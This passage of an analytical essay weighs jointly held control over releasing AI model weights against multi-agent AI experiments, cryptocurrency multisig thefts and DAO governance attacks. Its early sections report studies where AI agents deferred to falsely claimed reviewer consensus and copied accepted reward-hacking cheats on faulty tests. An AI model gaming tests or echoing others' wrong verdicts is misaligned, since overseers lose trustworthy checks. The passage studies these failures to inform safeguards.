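In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients whose requests ranged from harmless to unethical. The work from teams of Opus 4.1 was again less ethical. The gap was smaller for most of the other models. All the models in the study came from one company, so other companies' models might behave differently.

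Each coder did only part of the job and could not block the finished program, whereas keyholders usually vote on the whole release. Keyholders are more like the coders if they divide up the review, with one testing a model for biological dangers and another for hacking skills. Each might then approve its own part while nobody considers whether the two abilities are dangerous together. The experiment is some reason to give one holder the duty to examine the complete model and the power to demand changes. This is a smaller step than giving one party the final decision, which Naumov and Tao's theorem would require to avoid shared blame.

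### Agreement as pressure

Earlier reviewers' opinions may influence an agent that reviews a model. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, gave three AI models a puzzle that required them to connect three facts in a computer log to find an identification code. Each prompt also included a wrong answer. Some prompts falsely claimed that other AI models would check the work. When a prompt named two or more of these invented checkers, it also said that they had already agreed on the wrong answer.

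The puzzles appeared alongside text from three existing collections of test questions. With text about software problems, the models found the right code this often:

| Checkers named in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One, with no stated opinion | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Two, agreed on the wrong answer | 23% | 83% | 100% |
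| Five, agreed on the wrong answer | 37% | 95% | 100% |

Despite the title, the results look more like conformity than the bystander effect. Mentioning a single checker changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and text. In the ninth, GPT-5.4 with one of the other collections, accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. The other large drops came when the prompt claimed that checkers agreed on a wrong answer. In most cases, going from two checkers to five did not lower accuracy further. The experiment did not test one checker who endorsed the wrong answer, or two who had no opinion, so it cannot fully separate the effect of agreement from the effect of a second checker.

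GPT-5.4 sometimes cited the right facts in its reasoning and still gave the checkers' answer. A keyholder who asks such a model for a second opinion could therefore get a repeat of the first. Errors often arise this way, because one mistaken review can spread to every reviewer who sees it. A simple precaution is to have each reviewer record a judgment before learning what the others think.

Using models from several companies may also help, but the evidence is mixed. On text from one collection, Gemini was right 64% of the time when the prompt named five other copies of Gemini and 80% when it named five copies of GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was also more easily misled by its own copies on the software text, but by copies of Claude on the collection used to test Gemini.

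### Cheating that spreads between agents

Real agents can also influence one another through their work, without stating an opinion. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade code written only to produce the answer the faulty test expected, and Vaid counted such code as cheating.

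Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labeled accepted or rejected. Cheating rose to 94% among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% among those that saw only honest work.

How the system approved work affected cheating more than how many agents shared the work, and being in a team was not enough to cause it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated, which Vaid traced to a sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and no such sentence.

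Accepted cheats may spread because agents take acceptance as permission, or because they see a working method in the record. Both explanations have some support. Agents copied the same cheat more often when it was labeled "accepted" than when it was labeled "rejected," but rejection did not stop the copying. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them afterwards still cheated.

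Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always worked honestly, and nothing was labeled. On the first problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

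The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study from 2026 in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so no company's models reliably avoid this.

For keyholders, the closest parallel is an exception that becomes a precedent. If one holder approves a model without completing the required tests and the system accepts the signature, the other holders, or the agents working for them, may conclude that the tests are optional. Each signature would still count as a separate approval, but the holders would no longer be deciding independently. Rejecting the signature later might not fully correct that impression. When Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalized the cheater, the share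 of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

Warnings worked better, provided they came early. In teams where one of six teammates had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, and to 2 after two warnings. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. In another experiment, the record of accepted work included an honest agent's note that it was aborting the task, and 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. A keyholder who finds a problem should therefore warn the others before anyone has signed.

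## What the record of jointly held cryptocurrency keys shows

Thieves test joint custody of cryptocurrency harder than a laboratory could, because defeating it may earn them hundreds of millions of dollars. Blockchains are public ledgers, so outsiders can often see what was moved and when. In five prominent failures, transfers required several approvals, but a single weakness was enough to defeat that requirement.

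| Case | Approvals required on paper | What was enough in practice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 | Access to one company's systems | $625 million |
| Multichain, 2023 | Several computers in a network | Reportedly, one person's cloud account | About $125 million |
| Bybit, 2025 | At least 3 signers | One altered display that the signers relied on | About $1.5 billion |
| Chainflip, 2026 | 100 of 150 | Apparently, one flaw in the keyholders' software | $12.6 million |
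| Parity, 2017 | Each wallet's owners chose | One user who held none of the keys | About $150 million, frozen |

### Keys under one roof

Ronin is the blockchain behind the video game *Axie Infinity*. In 2022 players brought money into the game through a bridge, which held their coins on the larger Ethereum blockchain and issued matching ones on Ronin. A withdrawal from the bridge needed approval from any five of nine validators, computers that check transactions. On March 23 thieves withdrew 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a digital coin worth one dollar. The theft totaled $625 million, according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*.

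Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of the nine validators. Ronin's *Back to Building* recounts that the thieves got into the company's systems through one employee and took control of all four, but they still needed a fifth signature. In November 2021, when the service was struggling with heavy traffic, the Axie DAO had let Sky Mavis sign certain transactions for the DAO's validator. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and in March the thieves used it to get the last signature.

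The other four validators had no chance to object, because the thieves did not need their approval. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) called the small number of validators the root cause of the break-in. Ronin planned to have 21 validators within three months and eventually more than 100. Adding validators would help only if organizations other than Sky Mavis ran them. If Sky Mavis could have signed for 51 validators out of 100, the same break-in would have given the attacker enough signatures under a majority rule.

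Ronin also raised the threshold from five to eight. It had chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. Suppose each of nine validators is behind 5% of the time, independently of the others. A five-of-nine rule would leave withdrawals stuck about 0.003% of the time, and an eight-of-nine rule 7% of the time. Keyholders who need to act often will be tempted to lower the threshold, or to let someone else sign for them as the Axie DAO did.

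Investors led by Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, put $150 million into Sky Mavis, which promised to use this and its own funds to repay every user. Ronin also promised that such large withdrawals would never again be possible without human involvement. Limits on withdrawals can reduce losses even when an approval threshold fails. In August 2024 a faulty upgrade let people withdraw money from the bridge without the required approvals, but a cap on single withdrawals limited the loss to about $12 million. The people who took the money returned it.

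Control was apparently even more concentrated at Multichain, another bridge. Multichain divided its keys among a network of computers so that no single machine held a complete one. In July 2023 about $125 million left its vaults without authorization. A week later the team announced that all the computers had been running under the personal cloud account of the chief executive, known as Zhaojun. Chinese police had detained Zhaojun in May and taken his computers, phones and backup keys. The rest of the team could not get into the account.

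Observers spotted the withdrawals within hours, but users did not learn about the account or the arrest until the team's announcement. By then Zhaojun's sister had moved some of the remaining money to accounts she controlled. The team said she did this to protect the money and that police had since detained her too. Multichain then shut down. The team did not identify who took the $125 million, and the evidence that one person had control comes mainly from the team's own statement.

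Splitting a key among several machines does not spread control if one person can get into all of them. If an AI company split the key to its model among ten servers in a single cloud account, whoever controlled that account could get all ten pieces.

### Signers who approved something else

At Bybit, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, several people had to approve a transfer, but they relied on the same software to see what they were signing. The exchange kept a large store of ether in a multisig wallet that required at least three signers, according to the security firm NCC Group. On February 21, 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between two Bybit accounts. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the screen showed the intended destination, but the signatures gave thieves control of the wallet.

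The New York Times' *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025) reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was one of the people who approved the transfer, and that he learned of the theft 30 minutes later in a call from the chief financial officer. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

The false display came from Safe, the outside supplier of Bybit's wallet software, and the signers kept their keys. Bybit (2025) said that the thieves had obtained a Safe developer's credentials and that outside experts had found no sign of a break-in at Bybit.

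According to Ledger Insights, other organizations also used the altered software, but the thieves targeted only Bybit. If they had targeted the others too, companies with separate keys and staff could have approved false transactions on the same day. A group of AI companies that used one supplier's approval software would have the same weakness, even if they were otherwise independent.

The signers had another way to check the transaction, on the hardware device used for signing. They approved it without verifying its full details there, according to Andrew Fierman of the analysis firm Chainalysis, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. A signer who noticed a discrepancy could have refused and warned the others. If Bybit had more signers than the rule required, a refusal without a warning might only have sent the request to someone else.

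AI keyholders could be deceived in a similar way. A screen might describe a minor safety update while the signature authorizes the release of a different file. To guard against this, each keyholder could use equipment from a different supplier to calculate the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file does. If it matches the fingerprint of the model the safety testers examined, the keyholder knows it is the same model, but still relies on the tests to judge whether it is safe.

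Bybit moved most of its money out of Safe wallets on the day of the theft. It later reported that it had restored its reserves within 72 hours with help from partners and that no client had lost money. In Communications of the ACM, however, the finance writer Andrew Lokenauth describes a $400 million compensation fund and expects many victims to suffer significant losses. Bybit's account seems more plausible, since by its own figures it processed more than 350,000 withdrawal requests in the first 12 hours.

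### One flaw on many machines

Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, had far more keyholders than Ronin or Bybit. Each of its 150 validators was supposed to have only a share of the signing key, and 100 of them had to sign each transaction. The network also replaced the key every three days, according to Molly White, who keeps a public record of cryptocurrency failures.

If the validators had been independent, even an attacker with a 50% chance of breaking into each machine would have had only about a 1 in 37,000 chance of getting into at least 100. But on November 21, 2026, a thief took almost everything in Chainflip's Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults, about $12.6 million.

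Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), published two days later, found that the signatures were valid but the network had never requested them, so the validators had nothing to review or refuse. The thief had registered a new validator account the previous day. That account never joined the active group, but existing validators accepted connections from it, as they must for newcomers to join. Chainflip's investigation indicates that the thief then exploited a flaw in third-party networking software to copy key shares from the validators' machines, though some steps remain unconfirmed.

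If this account is right, the threshold of 100 gave little protection, because one flaw exposed enough machines to meet it. Replacing the key every three days did not help either, since fewer than 20 hours passed between the registration and the first theft.

An automatic monitor posted a warning eight minutes after the thief first took bitcoin. Chainflip was still evaluating the monitor, which had produced false alarms, and had not connected it to its staff alert system. The thief emptied the Ethereum vault 22 minutes after the warning, and a team member raised the alarm an hour after the first theft. A faster response might have saved about $5 million in the second vault.

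Chainflip activated new keys at 8:21 that morning and paused its service by 8:31, but the old key could still move the bitcoin left in the vault. The thief returned at 11:24 and took another 10.48 bitcoin, according to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, which summarizes the company's timeline. Similarly, if an AI project replaced the key to its encrypted weights, the old key would still open any copy made before the change.

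Chainflip offered the thief a 10% reward for returning the money and hired a firm to trace it. Six days after the theft, it had not announced how it would treat the users who lost money, according to EconoTimes' *Chainflip Quantifies $12.6 Million Vault Theft, Treatment Terms Unpublished* (2026).

A similar network, THORChain, had lost about $10.7 million in May 2026. THORChain said that a single operator who had recently joined took the money from one of its five vaults. The network required roughly two-thirds of a vault's operators to sign, or 12 in a group of 18, but anyone who collects enough leaked shares can use the key alone, according to THORChain's report. *One Bad Node* (Peterson, 2026) points out that other projects use the same cryptography, so the flaw could affect keyholders who have never dealt with THORChain.

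THORChain kept most of its funds because it had divided them among several vaults and paused trading and signing within eight minutes. Neither measure depended on how many operators had to approve a withdrawal.

A software fault can also defeat joint control without exposing any keys. In 2026 an attacker exploited a bug in Liquid, a network run by a federation of companies. The bug, in a cache of earlier results stored for reuse, undermined the protection against creating coins from nothing. Narula (2026) asks whether the federation was "security theater" and considers the same attack on a federation of 10,000 or even 100,000 members. If they had all run the same faulty software, they could all have accepted the same false transaction in good faith.

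Narula also explains that mathematically proving the cryptographic code correct would not have prevented the theft, because the error arose elsewhere in the system. Keyholders could reduce this danger by using programs written by different teams, so that a bug in one would not mislead everyone. They would have to pay for several programs and resolve any differences between their results, but that may be worthwhile for a decision as rare and irreversible as releasing a model's weights.

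### Code that any one person could break

Owners can also lose access to their money while every keyholder still has a working key. Parity Technologies wrote a popular multisig wallet for Ethereum. The owners of each wallet chose their own keyholders and threshold, but the wallets relied on one shared program for their basic functions.

In July 2017 a thief found a flaw in that program and took about 153,000 ether, then worth roughly $30 million, from three wallets. The same flaw exposed many other wallets. A group of volunteers used the flaw to move about 377,000 ether out of them before thieves could take it, and later returned it to the owners.

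The volunteers acted without the owners' permission. If they had waited for the keyholders of every wallet to agree, the thief might well have reached the money first. Their unilateral action helped the owners, and a rule requiring several approvals could have blocked it. But the owners needed rescuing only because one person could already bypass their thresholds, and they were lucky that the volunteers gave the money back.

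Parity replaced the shared program, but the new version had no owner, and anyone could claim it. On November 6 a user claimed ownership and then deleted the program, apparently by accident. By Parity's count, this froze 587 wallets containing 513,774 ether, worth about $150 million at the time. The user reported the deletion the same day. Wallet owners could still sign transactions with their keys, but they could not move the money even if all of them signed.

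A contributor had suggested a change in August that would have closed the gap. Parity treated the change as a convenience and left it for a later update. After the wallets froze, developers proposed a change to Ethereum that would have restored them, but the network never adopted it and the money is still frozen.

Someone who had no vote made the deletion, and it wrongly and permanently blocked the keyholders. Joint custody of an AI model could fail in the same way if an error in the approval software locked out all the keyholders. Without a backup, they could not use the model, even in an emergency, until they had trained it again.

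### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

These cases show several ways a threshold can fail, but not how often it does. Suppose thieves robbed ten multisigs and ten single-key wallets in a year. If there were 1,000 multisigs and 100,000 single-key wallets, multisigs would have been robbed at 100 times the rate of single-key wallets. If the totals were reversed, they would have been robbed at one hundredth the rate.

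There is no good public count of how many wallets of each kind exist, how much they hold and how many fail. Around the time of the Bybit theft, Safe advertised that its customers' wallets held more than $100 billion, which would mean the thieves took roughly 1.5% of the total. But that total changes with coin prices, and it includes wallets with only one keyholder, which Safe's software also allows. It also covers only one supplier, so it can't provide a failure rate for multisigs in general.

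Thieves have taken large sums that were protected by a single key. In April 2026 KelpDAO lost $292 million because one signer could approve messages between blockchains alone, according to Runtime Verification. Safeheron's *The $300M Lost Post-Mortem* describes how Resolv Labs lost $25 million in the same way. Safeheron sells wallet security, so it has an interest in such stories, but its article also covers Drift, which had a multisig and still lost at least $275 million. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) attributes both the Drift and KelpDAO thefts to weaknesses in the people and operations around the software. These two losses, which were similar in size, do not establish whether a multisig or a single signer is safer.

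Statistics on stolen keys do not settle this either. The newsletter Killchain cites a Chainalysis estimate that compromised private keys accounted for 43.8% of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2024, but the estimate does not separate single keys from keys to a multisig wallet.

Even an accurate failure rate could be misleading, because people have more reason to set up a multisig when they have a lot to protect. A government's hackers might spend months trying to rob a wallet that holds $1.5 billion but ignore one that holds $500. Multisigs could therefore fail more often than single-key wallets while still making any given sum safer. To test whether they do make it safer, researchers would have to compare multisigs with single-key wallets that held similar amounts and faced similar attackers.

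A theft that a threshold prevents may leave no public record. If a thief steals two keys, needs three and gives up, the owners have little reason to announce the attempt. Ronin came close to being such a case. The thieves had four of the five signatures they needed, and might have got no further if someone had revoked the Axie DAO's permission in December.

Cases where shared control wrongly blocks an action can be just as hard to count. Owners who lose two of the three keys to a two-of-three multisig wallet can no longer reach their money, but there is no theft, so no one investigates. The frozen Parity wallets attracted attention because 587 of them froze at once.

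### Money can come back, but copied weights cannot

In October 2026 thieves robbed Binance. The public evidence shows only that the keys to individual Binance wallets signed the transfers, so the theft can't be counted as a failure of joint custody. It does show how much money victims can sometimes save after a theft. Tomlin (2026), in *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum*, reports that about $2.4 billion taken from Binance's Ethereum wallets was frozen or blacklisted within a day. That is roughly the amount the thieves had taken in USDC and USDT, digital dollars whose issuers can block stolen coins.

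The thieves who robbed Bybit took ether, which has no issuer that can block it. By August 2026, a year and a half after the theft, Bybit had recovered $48.4 million, and exchanges and other companies had frozen another $30.5 million. Together, these amounts were only about 5% of the loss.

Validators can sometimes freeze money too if enough of them cooperate, and this joint control helped to reverse a May 2025 theft from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The validators blocked $162 million by refusing to process the thief's transactions. Chainflow, a company that runs validators, says that validators representing more than 90% of the network's stake then supported moving the money into a multisig so that users could get it back.

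No group of AI keyholders could do the same with leaked weights. Even a thief who returned a stolen model could keep a copy, which is impossible with coins. Sky Mavis and Bybit could also replace their users' stolen coins with others of equal value, but a company that leaks a dangerous model cannot make it secret again.

Theft of model weights may also be harder to detect than theft of cryptocurrency. Sky Mavis took six days to notice the theft of $625 million, even though it was recorded on a public ledger. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the keyholders may not learn about the theft until the model appears online, if it ever does.

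Some of the measures that limited losses in cryptocurrency are therefore less useful for AI. Dividing money equally among five vaults saves four-fifths of it if a thief empties one, but a single complete copy of a model gives a thief everything. A cap on withdrawals has a closer equivalent in Anthropic's limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold Claude Opus 4's weights. These limits would give staff more time to notice and stop a theft before the copy is complete.

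The cryptocurrency record may exaggerate the danger in other ways. Thieves can spend or sell coins within minutes, whereas running a stolen frontier model takes expensive computers. Chainflip also had to accept connections from strangers who wanted to become validators, while an AI project could choose its keyholders and keep everyone else off the keyholders' network. That would make an attack like the one on Chainflip harder, but choosing keyholders carefully would not have protected Bybit, because its signers were its own people and the weakness was at a supplier.

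## What the record of votes in token-governed organizations shows

To rob Bybit, thieves had to deceive a few particular people. A DAO has no fixed list of signers, and anyone who holds its tokens can vote. Most DAOs count only the votes cast, so someone who wants control has to outvote only the holders who take part, and can usually buy votes to do so. This makes a harmful decision easier to pass than the number of holders, which may be in the thousands, would suggest.

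### From proposal to execution

The procedure at Compound, a service for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency, is typical. Under its 2024 rules, anyone who held or represented 25,000 of its 10 million tokens could submit a proposal, along with the code to carry it out. After about two days of review, the system recorded how many votes each person had, and voting lasted about three more days. A proposal passed if it received at least 400,000 votes in favor and more votes for than against. After another two days, anyone could run the code without an official's approval.

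People can buy or borrow tokens before a vote and sell or return them afterwards, so a voter need not care what happens to the organization later. Many other holders never vote. A holder who ignores a proposal leaves the decision to everyone else, whereas a signer who ignores a request under a five-of-nine multisig withholds an approval.

Many DAOs set a minimum turnout, or quorum, to prevent a handful of people from deciding. Let *q* be the minimum, as a share of all tokens, and let *H* be the share that votes against a harmful proposal. An attacker who votes last needs a share *A* that satisfies two conditions:

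A > H and A + H ≥ q

With a minimum of 4%, the attacker needs this many tokens:

| Tokens voting against | If all votes count towards the minimum | If only votes in favor count |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 1% | 3% | 4% |
| 2% | Just over 2% | 4% |
| 10% | Just over 10% | Just over 10% |

When all votes count toward the minimum turnout, a few opponents can help the attacker reach it by voting. Compound avoids this by counting only votes in favor. Under either rule, control costs much more than the tokens needed to meet the minimum only if many opponents vote. If all of a DAO's tokens together are worth $1 million, 2% of them cost about $20,000, even if the DAO controls far more money.

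### Thousands of holders and no quick response

The best-known early DAO, called The DAO, was an investment fund whose investors were supposed to vote on which projects to finance. In 2016 thousands of people put in ether worth about $150 million. In late May several researchers called for a pause because they had found weaknesses in the voting rules. On June 17, before the fund had financed anything, someone exploited a different flaw, in its code, to move about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the total, into a separate account.

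The holders could not respond in time because an ordinary proposal needed two weeks of debate, and one that moved the whole fund needed a turnout of about 53%. A few volunteers exploited the same flaw to rescue most of the remaining ether without asking the holders. The DAO's rules prevented anyone, including the thief, from withdrawing the moved ether for several weeks.

That delay allowed the wider Ethereum network to intervene. On July 20 most of the people who ran its computers adopted new software that moved the ether to an account from which The DAO's holders could claim refunds. In an informal poll beforehand, with votes weighted by ether, about 87% of the vote favored the change, but holders of only around 5% of all ether took part. Some people who thought the network should never rewrite its records to reverse a loss kept the old version running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic,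 on which the thief still had the coins.

The DAO may also have been a weaker test of wide control than its thousands of holders suggest. Curators had to approve each proposal before holders could vote on it. According to a summary on JD Supra, the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that voting rights did not give holders meaningful control. The proposals contained too little detail, and it was hard for holders to organize because they were scattered and used pseudonyms.

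### Votes that people borrowed or bought

Beanstalk issued a digital coin designed to stay at one dollar. A proposal could take effect immediately if it had a two-thirds majority and had been public for a day. On April 17, 2022, an attacker reached two-thirds with votes held for a single transaction. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* explains that the attacker got the votes by borrowing more than $1 billion and repaid the loan before the transaction ended.

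*Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022), a statement from the project's developers, put the theft at about $77 million, not counting Beanstalk's own coins. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reports a $182 million estimate from the security company PeckShield that seems to include those coins. The two-thirds threshold was demanding, but it gave no protection when one person could briefly own most of the votes. Holders had a day to notice the proposal, but the transfer immediately followed the vote.

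In May 2023, voters at Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, approved a proposal whose code did more than its description said. The code let the attacker who proposed it create more than 1 million votes, enough to outvote everyone else. Fortune (2023) reported that the attacker had sold about 470,000 tokens and sent 572 ether, worth about $1 million, through Tornado Cash. The attacker then proposed to hand control back, and a vote restored it. The other token holders were relying on the attacker's goodwill, because they could not have forced that outcome.

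Compound's Proposal 289 would have moved 499,000 of the DAO's tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product run by a group called the Golden Boys. Earlier versions had failed, but this one passed on a Sunday in July 2024 by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Critics called it an attack on the treasury, although it involved no false description. Supporters replied that they had won under the rules. Before the transfer took place, the group's leader, known as Humpy, withdrew the proposal in return for a plan to share some of Compound's income with token holders.

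Holders voted only about 13% of Compound's tokens, and opponents lost by about 0.5% of all tokens. That margin was worth a little over $2 million at the time, less than a tenth of the money at stake. The two-day delay after the vote gave the losing side time to negotiate.

In September 2026 an attacker took over two applications, Astroport and Drop, through a vote on Neutron, a blockchain whose developers had put it into long-term maintenance in June. The proposal was titled "AI Agent Takeover," although nothing in the public accounts suggests that an AI agent was responsible. The attacker reportedly spent $20,199 on tokens (Toon, 2026, *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*). The two applications held about $9.5 million, roughly 470 times as much.

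The proposal was on a fast track with a shortened vote. According to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage* (2026), the attacker committed the tokens 12 minutes before voting closed. Even an attentive opponent would have had little time to see the danger, find other holders and persuade them to vote.

A similar last-minute vote seems to have decided control of Hifi Finance, a lending service, in October. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026) cites a blockchain researcher known as Spreek, who said that the winner created 25 million new tokens and that about $1 million of users' collateral then left the service. The account comes from one researcher, so its details are less certain than those of the Neutron case.

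Most of these attackers wanted something the other holders did not, so the cases provide little evidence about honest mistakes. They do show that one outsider can control what a group does even when it has thousands of well-meaning members. An AI project could forbid keyholders from selling their votes, but it would also have to consider that a company holding a key could be sold. If a struggling company holds one of ten keys, a buyer can get the key by acquiring the company, which may be worth far less than the model.

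### How few holders decide a vote

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 active DAOs on Ethereum, chosen for their large treasuries. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. Thirty-six of the DAOs require holders to register their tokens before voting, and on average holders in those DAOs had registered only 21% of eligible tokens. Turnout can be lower still, because people who register do not always vote.

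Many of the missing tokens are on exchanges or in lending services, where their owners usually cannot vote with them. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and lending services held more tokens than were registered to vote. Allowing exchanges to vote would raise turnout but could let one company decide the outcome. Binance holds the most tokens in Lido, a DAO that requires no registration, and Pahari and colleagues say its stake is large enough to guarantee the outcome of a vote.

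Even among people who vote, a few often decide the result. Pahari and colleagues cite earlier research on Compound, where an average of three voters cast a majority of the votes. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) examined votes at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, from September 2020 to April 2022. The largest voter cast an average of 46% of the votes, although concentration declined gradually. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of research on DAOs, describes an analysis of 872 of them. In 7.5%, the founders, developers and other insiders had enough votes on average to decide matters alone.

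These figures count wallets, not people. One person may own several wallets, which would make control more concentrated than it looks. A wallet may also belong to a delegate who votes for thousands of others, in which case the decision has wider support than the count suggests.

DAOs introduced delegation so that busy holders could give their votes to someone who reads the proposals. It can raise turnout, but *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) finds that it often makes power more unequal. In a fifth of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the ten largest delegates held over 5 percentage points more of the voting power than the ten largest direct voters. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the gap was 19.5 points. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, it made little difference.

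Rules that reward long-term commitment can have the same effect. To favor patient voters, Curve, another exchange, gives the most votes and income to holders who lock up their tokens for four years. Many holders instead give their tokens to a company called Convex, which locks them up and issues other tokens that the holders can sell at any time. The holders receive most of the income, but Convex gets the votes and now has 53% of Curve's voting power.

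Abracadabra, which issued another coin designed to stay at one dollar, is an extreme case of low turnout. In September 2026 the project proposed to wind down, when its 22 million coins in circulation were backed by only $900,000, or about 4 cents per coin. White reports that two wallets voted on the proposal, and one person may have owned both.

A vote in June with similarly low participation had handed the project to a new group, which promised to revive it. Days later, the project's treasury wallets sold about $500,000 of its coins. In July, wallets under the project's control moved another $8.3 million without explanation. The wind-down proposal does not mention that money. Closing the project may still have been sensible, but with only two people voting, there was almost no one to question where the $8.3 million had gone.

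Turnout is probably even lower in fading projects than the studies suggest. Pahari and colleagues studied only large DAOs that had voted in the previous six months. Neutron was dangerous partly because its tokens had become cheap while its applications still held other people's money. AI keyholders could similarly lose interest in an old model while it can still do harm. If a rule counts only the keyholders who respond, the number of people needed to release the model will fall as others stop responding.

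Requiring approval from a share of all eligible tokens instead would prevent this, but it could block every proposal. In 32 of the 36 DAOs with registration, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens, so no proposal could have passed under a rule that required approval from half of all eligible tokens. Such a rule is easier to use among ten organizations with a duty to reply than among thousands of strangers.

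Low turnout does not necessarily let a malicious proposal pass. Indexed Finance, which ran cryptocurrency investment funds, nearly lost its treasury to one because so few people were voting. Pahari and colleagues recount that a prominent member raised the alarm and many token holders voted against the proposal at the last minute. The large membership helped only because someone had read the proposal and could reach the others in time.

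### Delays, locks and vetoes

A delay between a vote and its execution would have helped in several of these cases. Bonk DAO, which manages funds for the cryptocurrency BONK, had no such delay, and on July 6, 2026, an attacker with enough tokens to pass a proposal took money from its treasury. Hypernative (2026), a company that sells monitoring for such attacks, points out that code audits could not have caught the proposal, because it did only what the code allowed.

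A delay helps only if somebody is watching during it and somebody has the power to cancel the action. A two-day wait before releasing a model's weights would be useful if it gave a keyholder time to show that the safety report was false. It would achieve nothing if the keyholders learned of the release only when it happened, or if they could object but not stop it.

Fast tracks for urgent proposals remove much of this protection. Beanstalk and Neutron both had one, and in both cases the attacker used it. An emergency procedure for an AI model could avoid this problem by covering only decisions to stop the model, like the lower thresholds for stopping discussed earlier. Proposals to release the model would then have to wait, even if a keyholder considered them urgent.

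Some DAOs require voters to lock up their tokens, so that they lose money if their decision harms the organization. In the study by Pahari and colleagues, no DAO with this rule had suffered an attack by someone who bought votes. In a count of 28 attacks on DAOs that the study cites, 10 attackers had bought tokens on the open market. But Neutron's attacker also locked up tokens, and losing $20,199 did not deter someone who could gain millions.

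Cosmos Hub, a blockchain connected to Neutron, requires a turnout of 40% and also allows voters to veto proposals. Proposals can reach that turnout partly because validators vote on behalf of people who have entrusted tokens to them, unless those people vote themselves. An attacker would therefore need to buy far more votes than on Neutron, but a few large validators have much of the influence.

Voters on Cosmos Hub can also choose "no with veto." *GravityBridge IBC reactivation* explains that this option is for spam, proposals that disproportionately harm a minority, and violations of the rules. If more than a third of the votes are vetoes, the proposal fails even if all the other votes favor it. To pass a proposal, an attacker therefore needs at least twice as many votes as the opponents who veto it. If holders of 10% of all tokens veto, the attacker needs 20%, but if holders of only 0.1%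 do, 0.2% is enough unless there is a minimum turnout.

An independent code review before the vote could have exposed the proposal at Tornado Cash. Ronghui Gu of the auditing firm CertiK told Fortune that DAOs should pay for such audits, but that auditing every proposal is expensive and slows voting.

### The validators who stopped Neutron's attacker

Neutron's voting rules failed, but a group that had no part in the vote limited the damage. Pausing Neutron trapped about $5 million. The attacker had moved some of the money to Cosmos Hub, whose validators then halted that network for 24 hours and 48 minutes. The attacker got away with $1.8 million, about a fifth of the total.

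During the halt, the validators agreed to move the attacker's remaining coins on Cosmos Hub into a multisig held by companies that run validators. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* puts the amount at about 1.73 million ATOM, the network's currency, while Toon and Whale Alert give about 1.2 million. Either amount was worth more than what the attacker kept.

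The halt also affected people who had nothing to do with Neutron. Nobody could make a payment on Cosmos Hub for a day, although the attacker had not broken into it.

Many independent parties can sometimes stop a system much faster than they can repair it. On Cosmos Hub, validators with just over a third of the voting power can halt the network if they stop taking part. To repair it, nearly all validators must install and test the same new software. In August 2026 thieves exploited a flaw in software from Cosmos Labs about 20 hours after the company released a fix. The Block's *Cosmos Labs says it wrongly cleared the bug* (2026) quotes the complaint that this was "not a realistic window" for coordinating an upgrade across 38 independent validators. The release notes did not describe the flaw, so the validators also had little reason to hurry.

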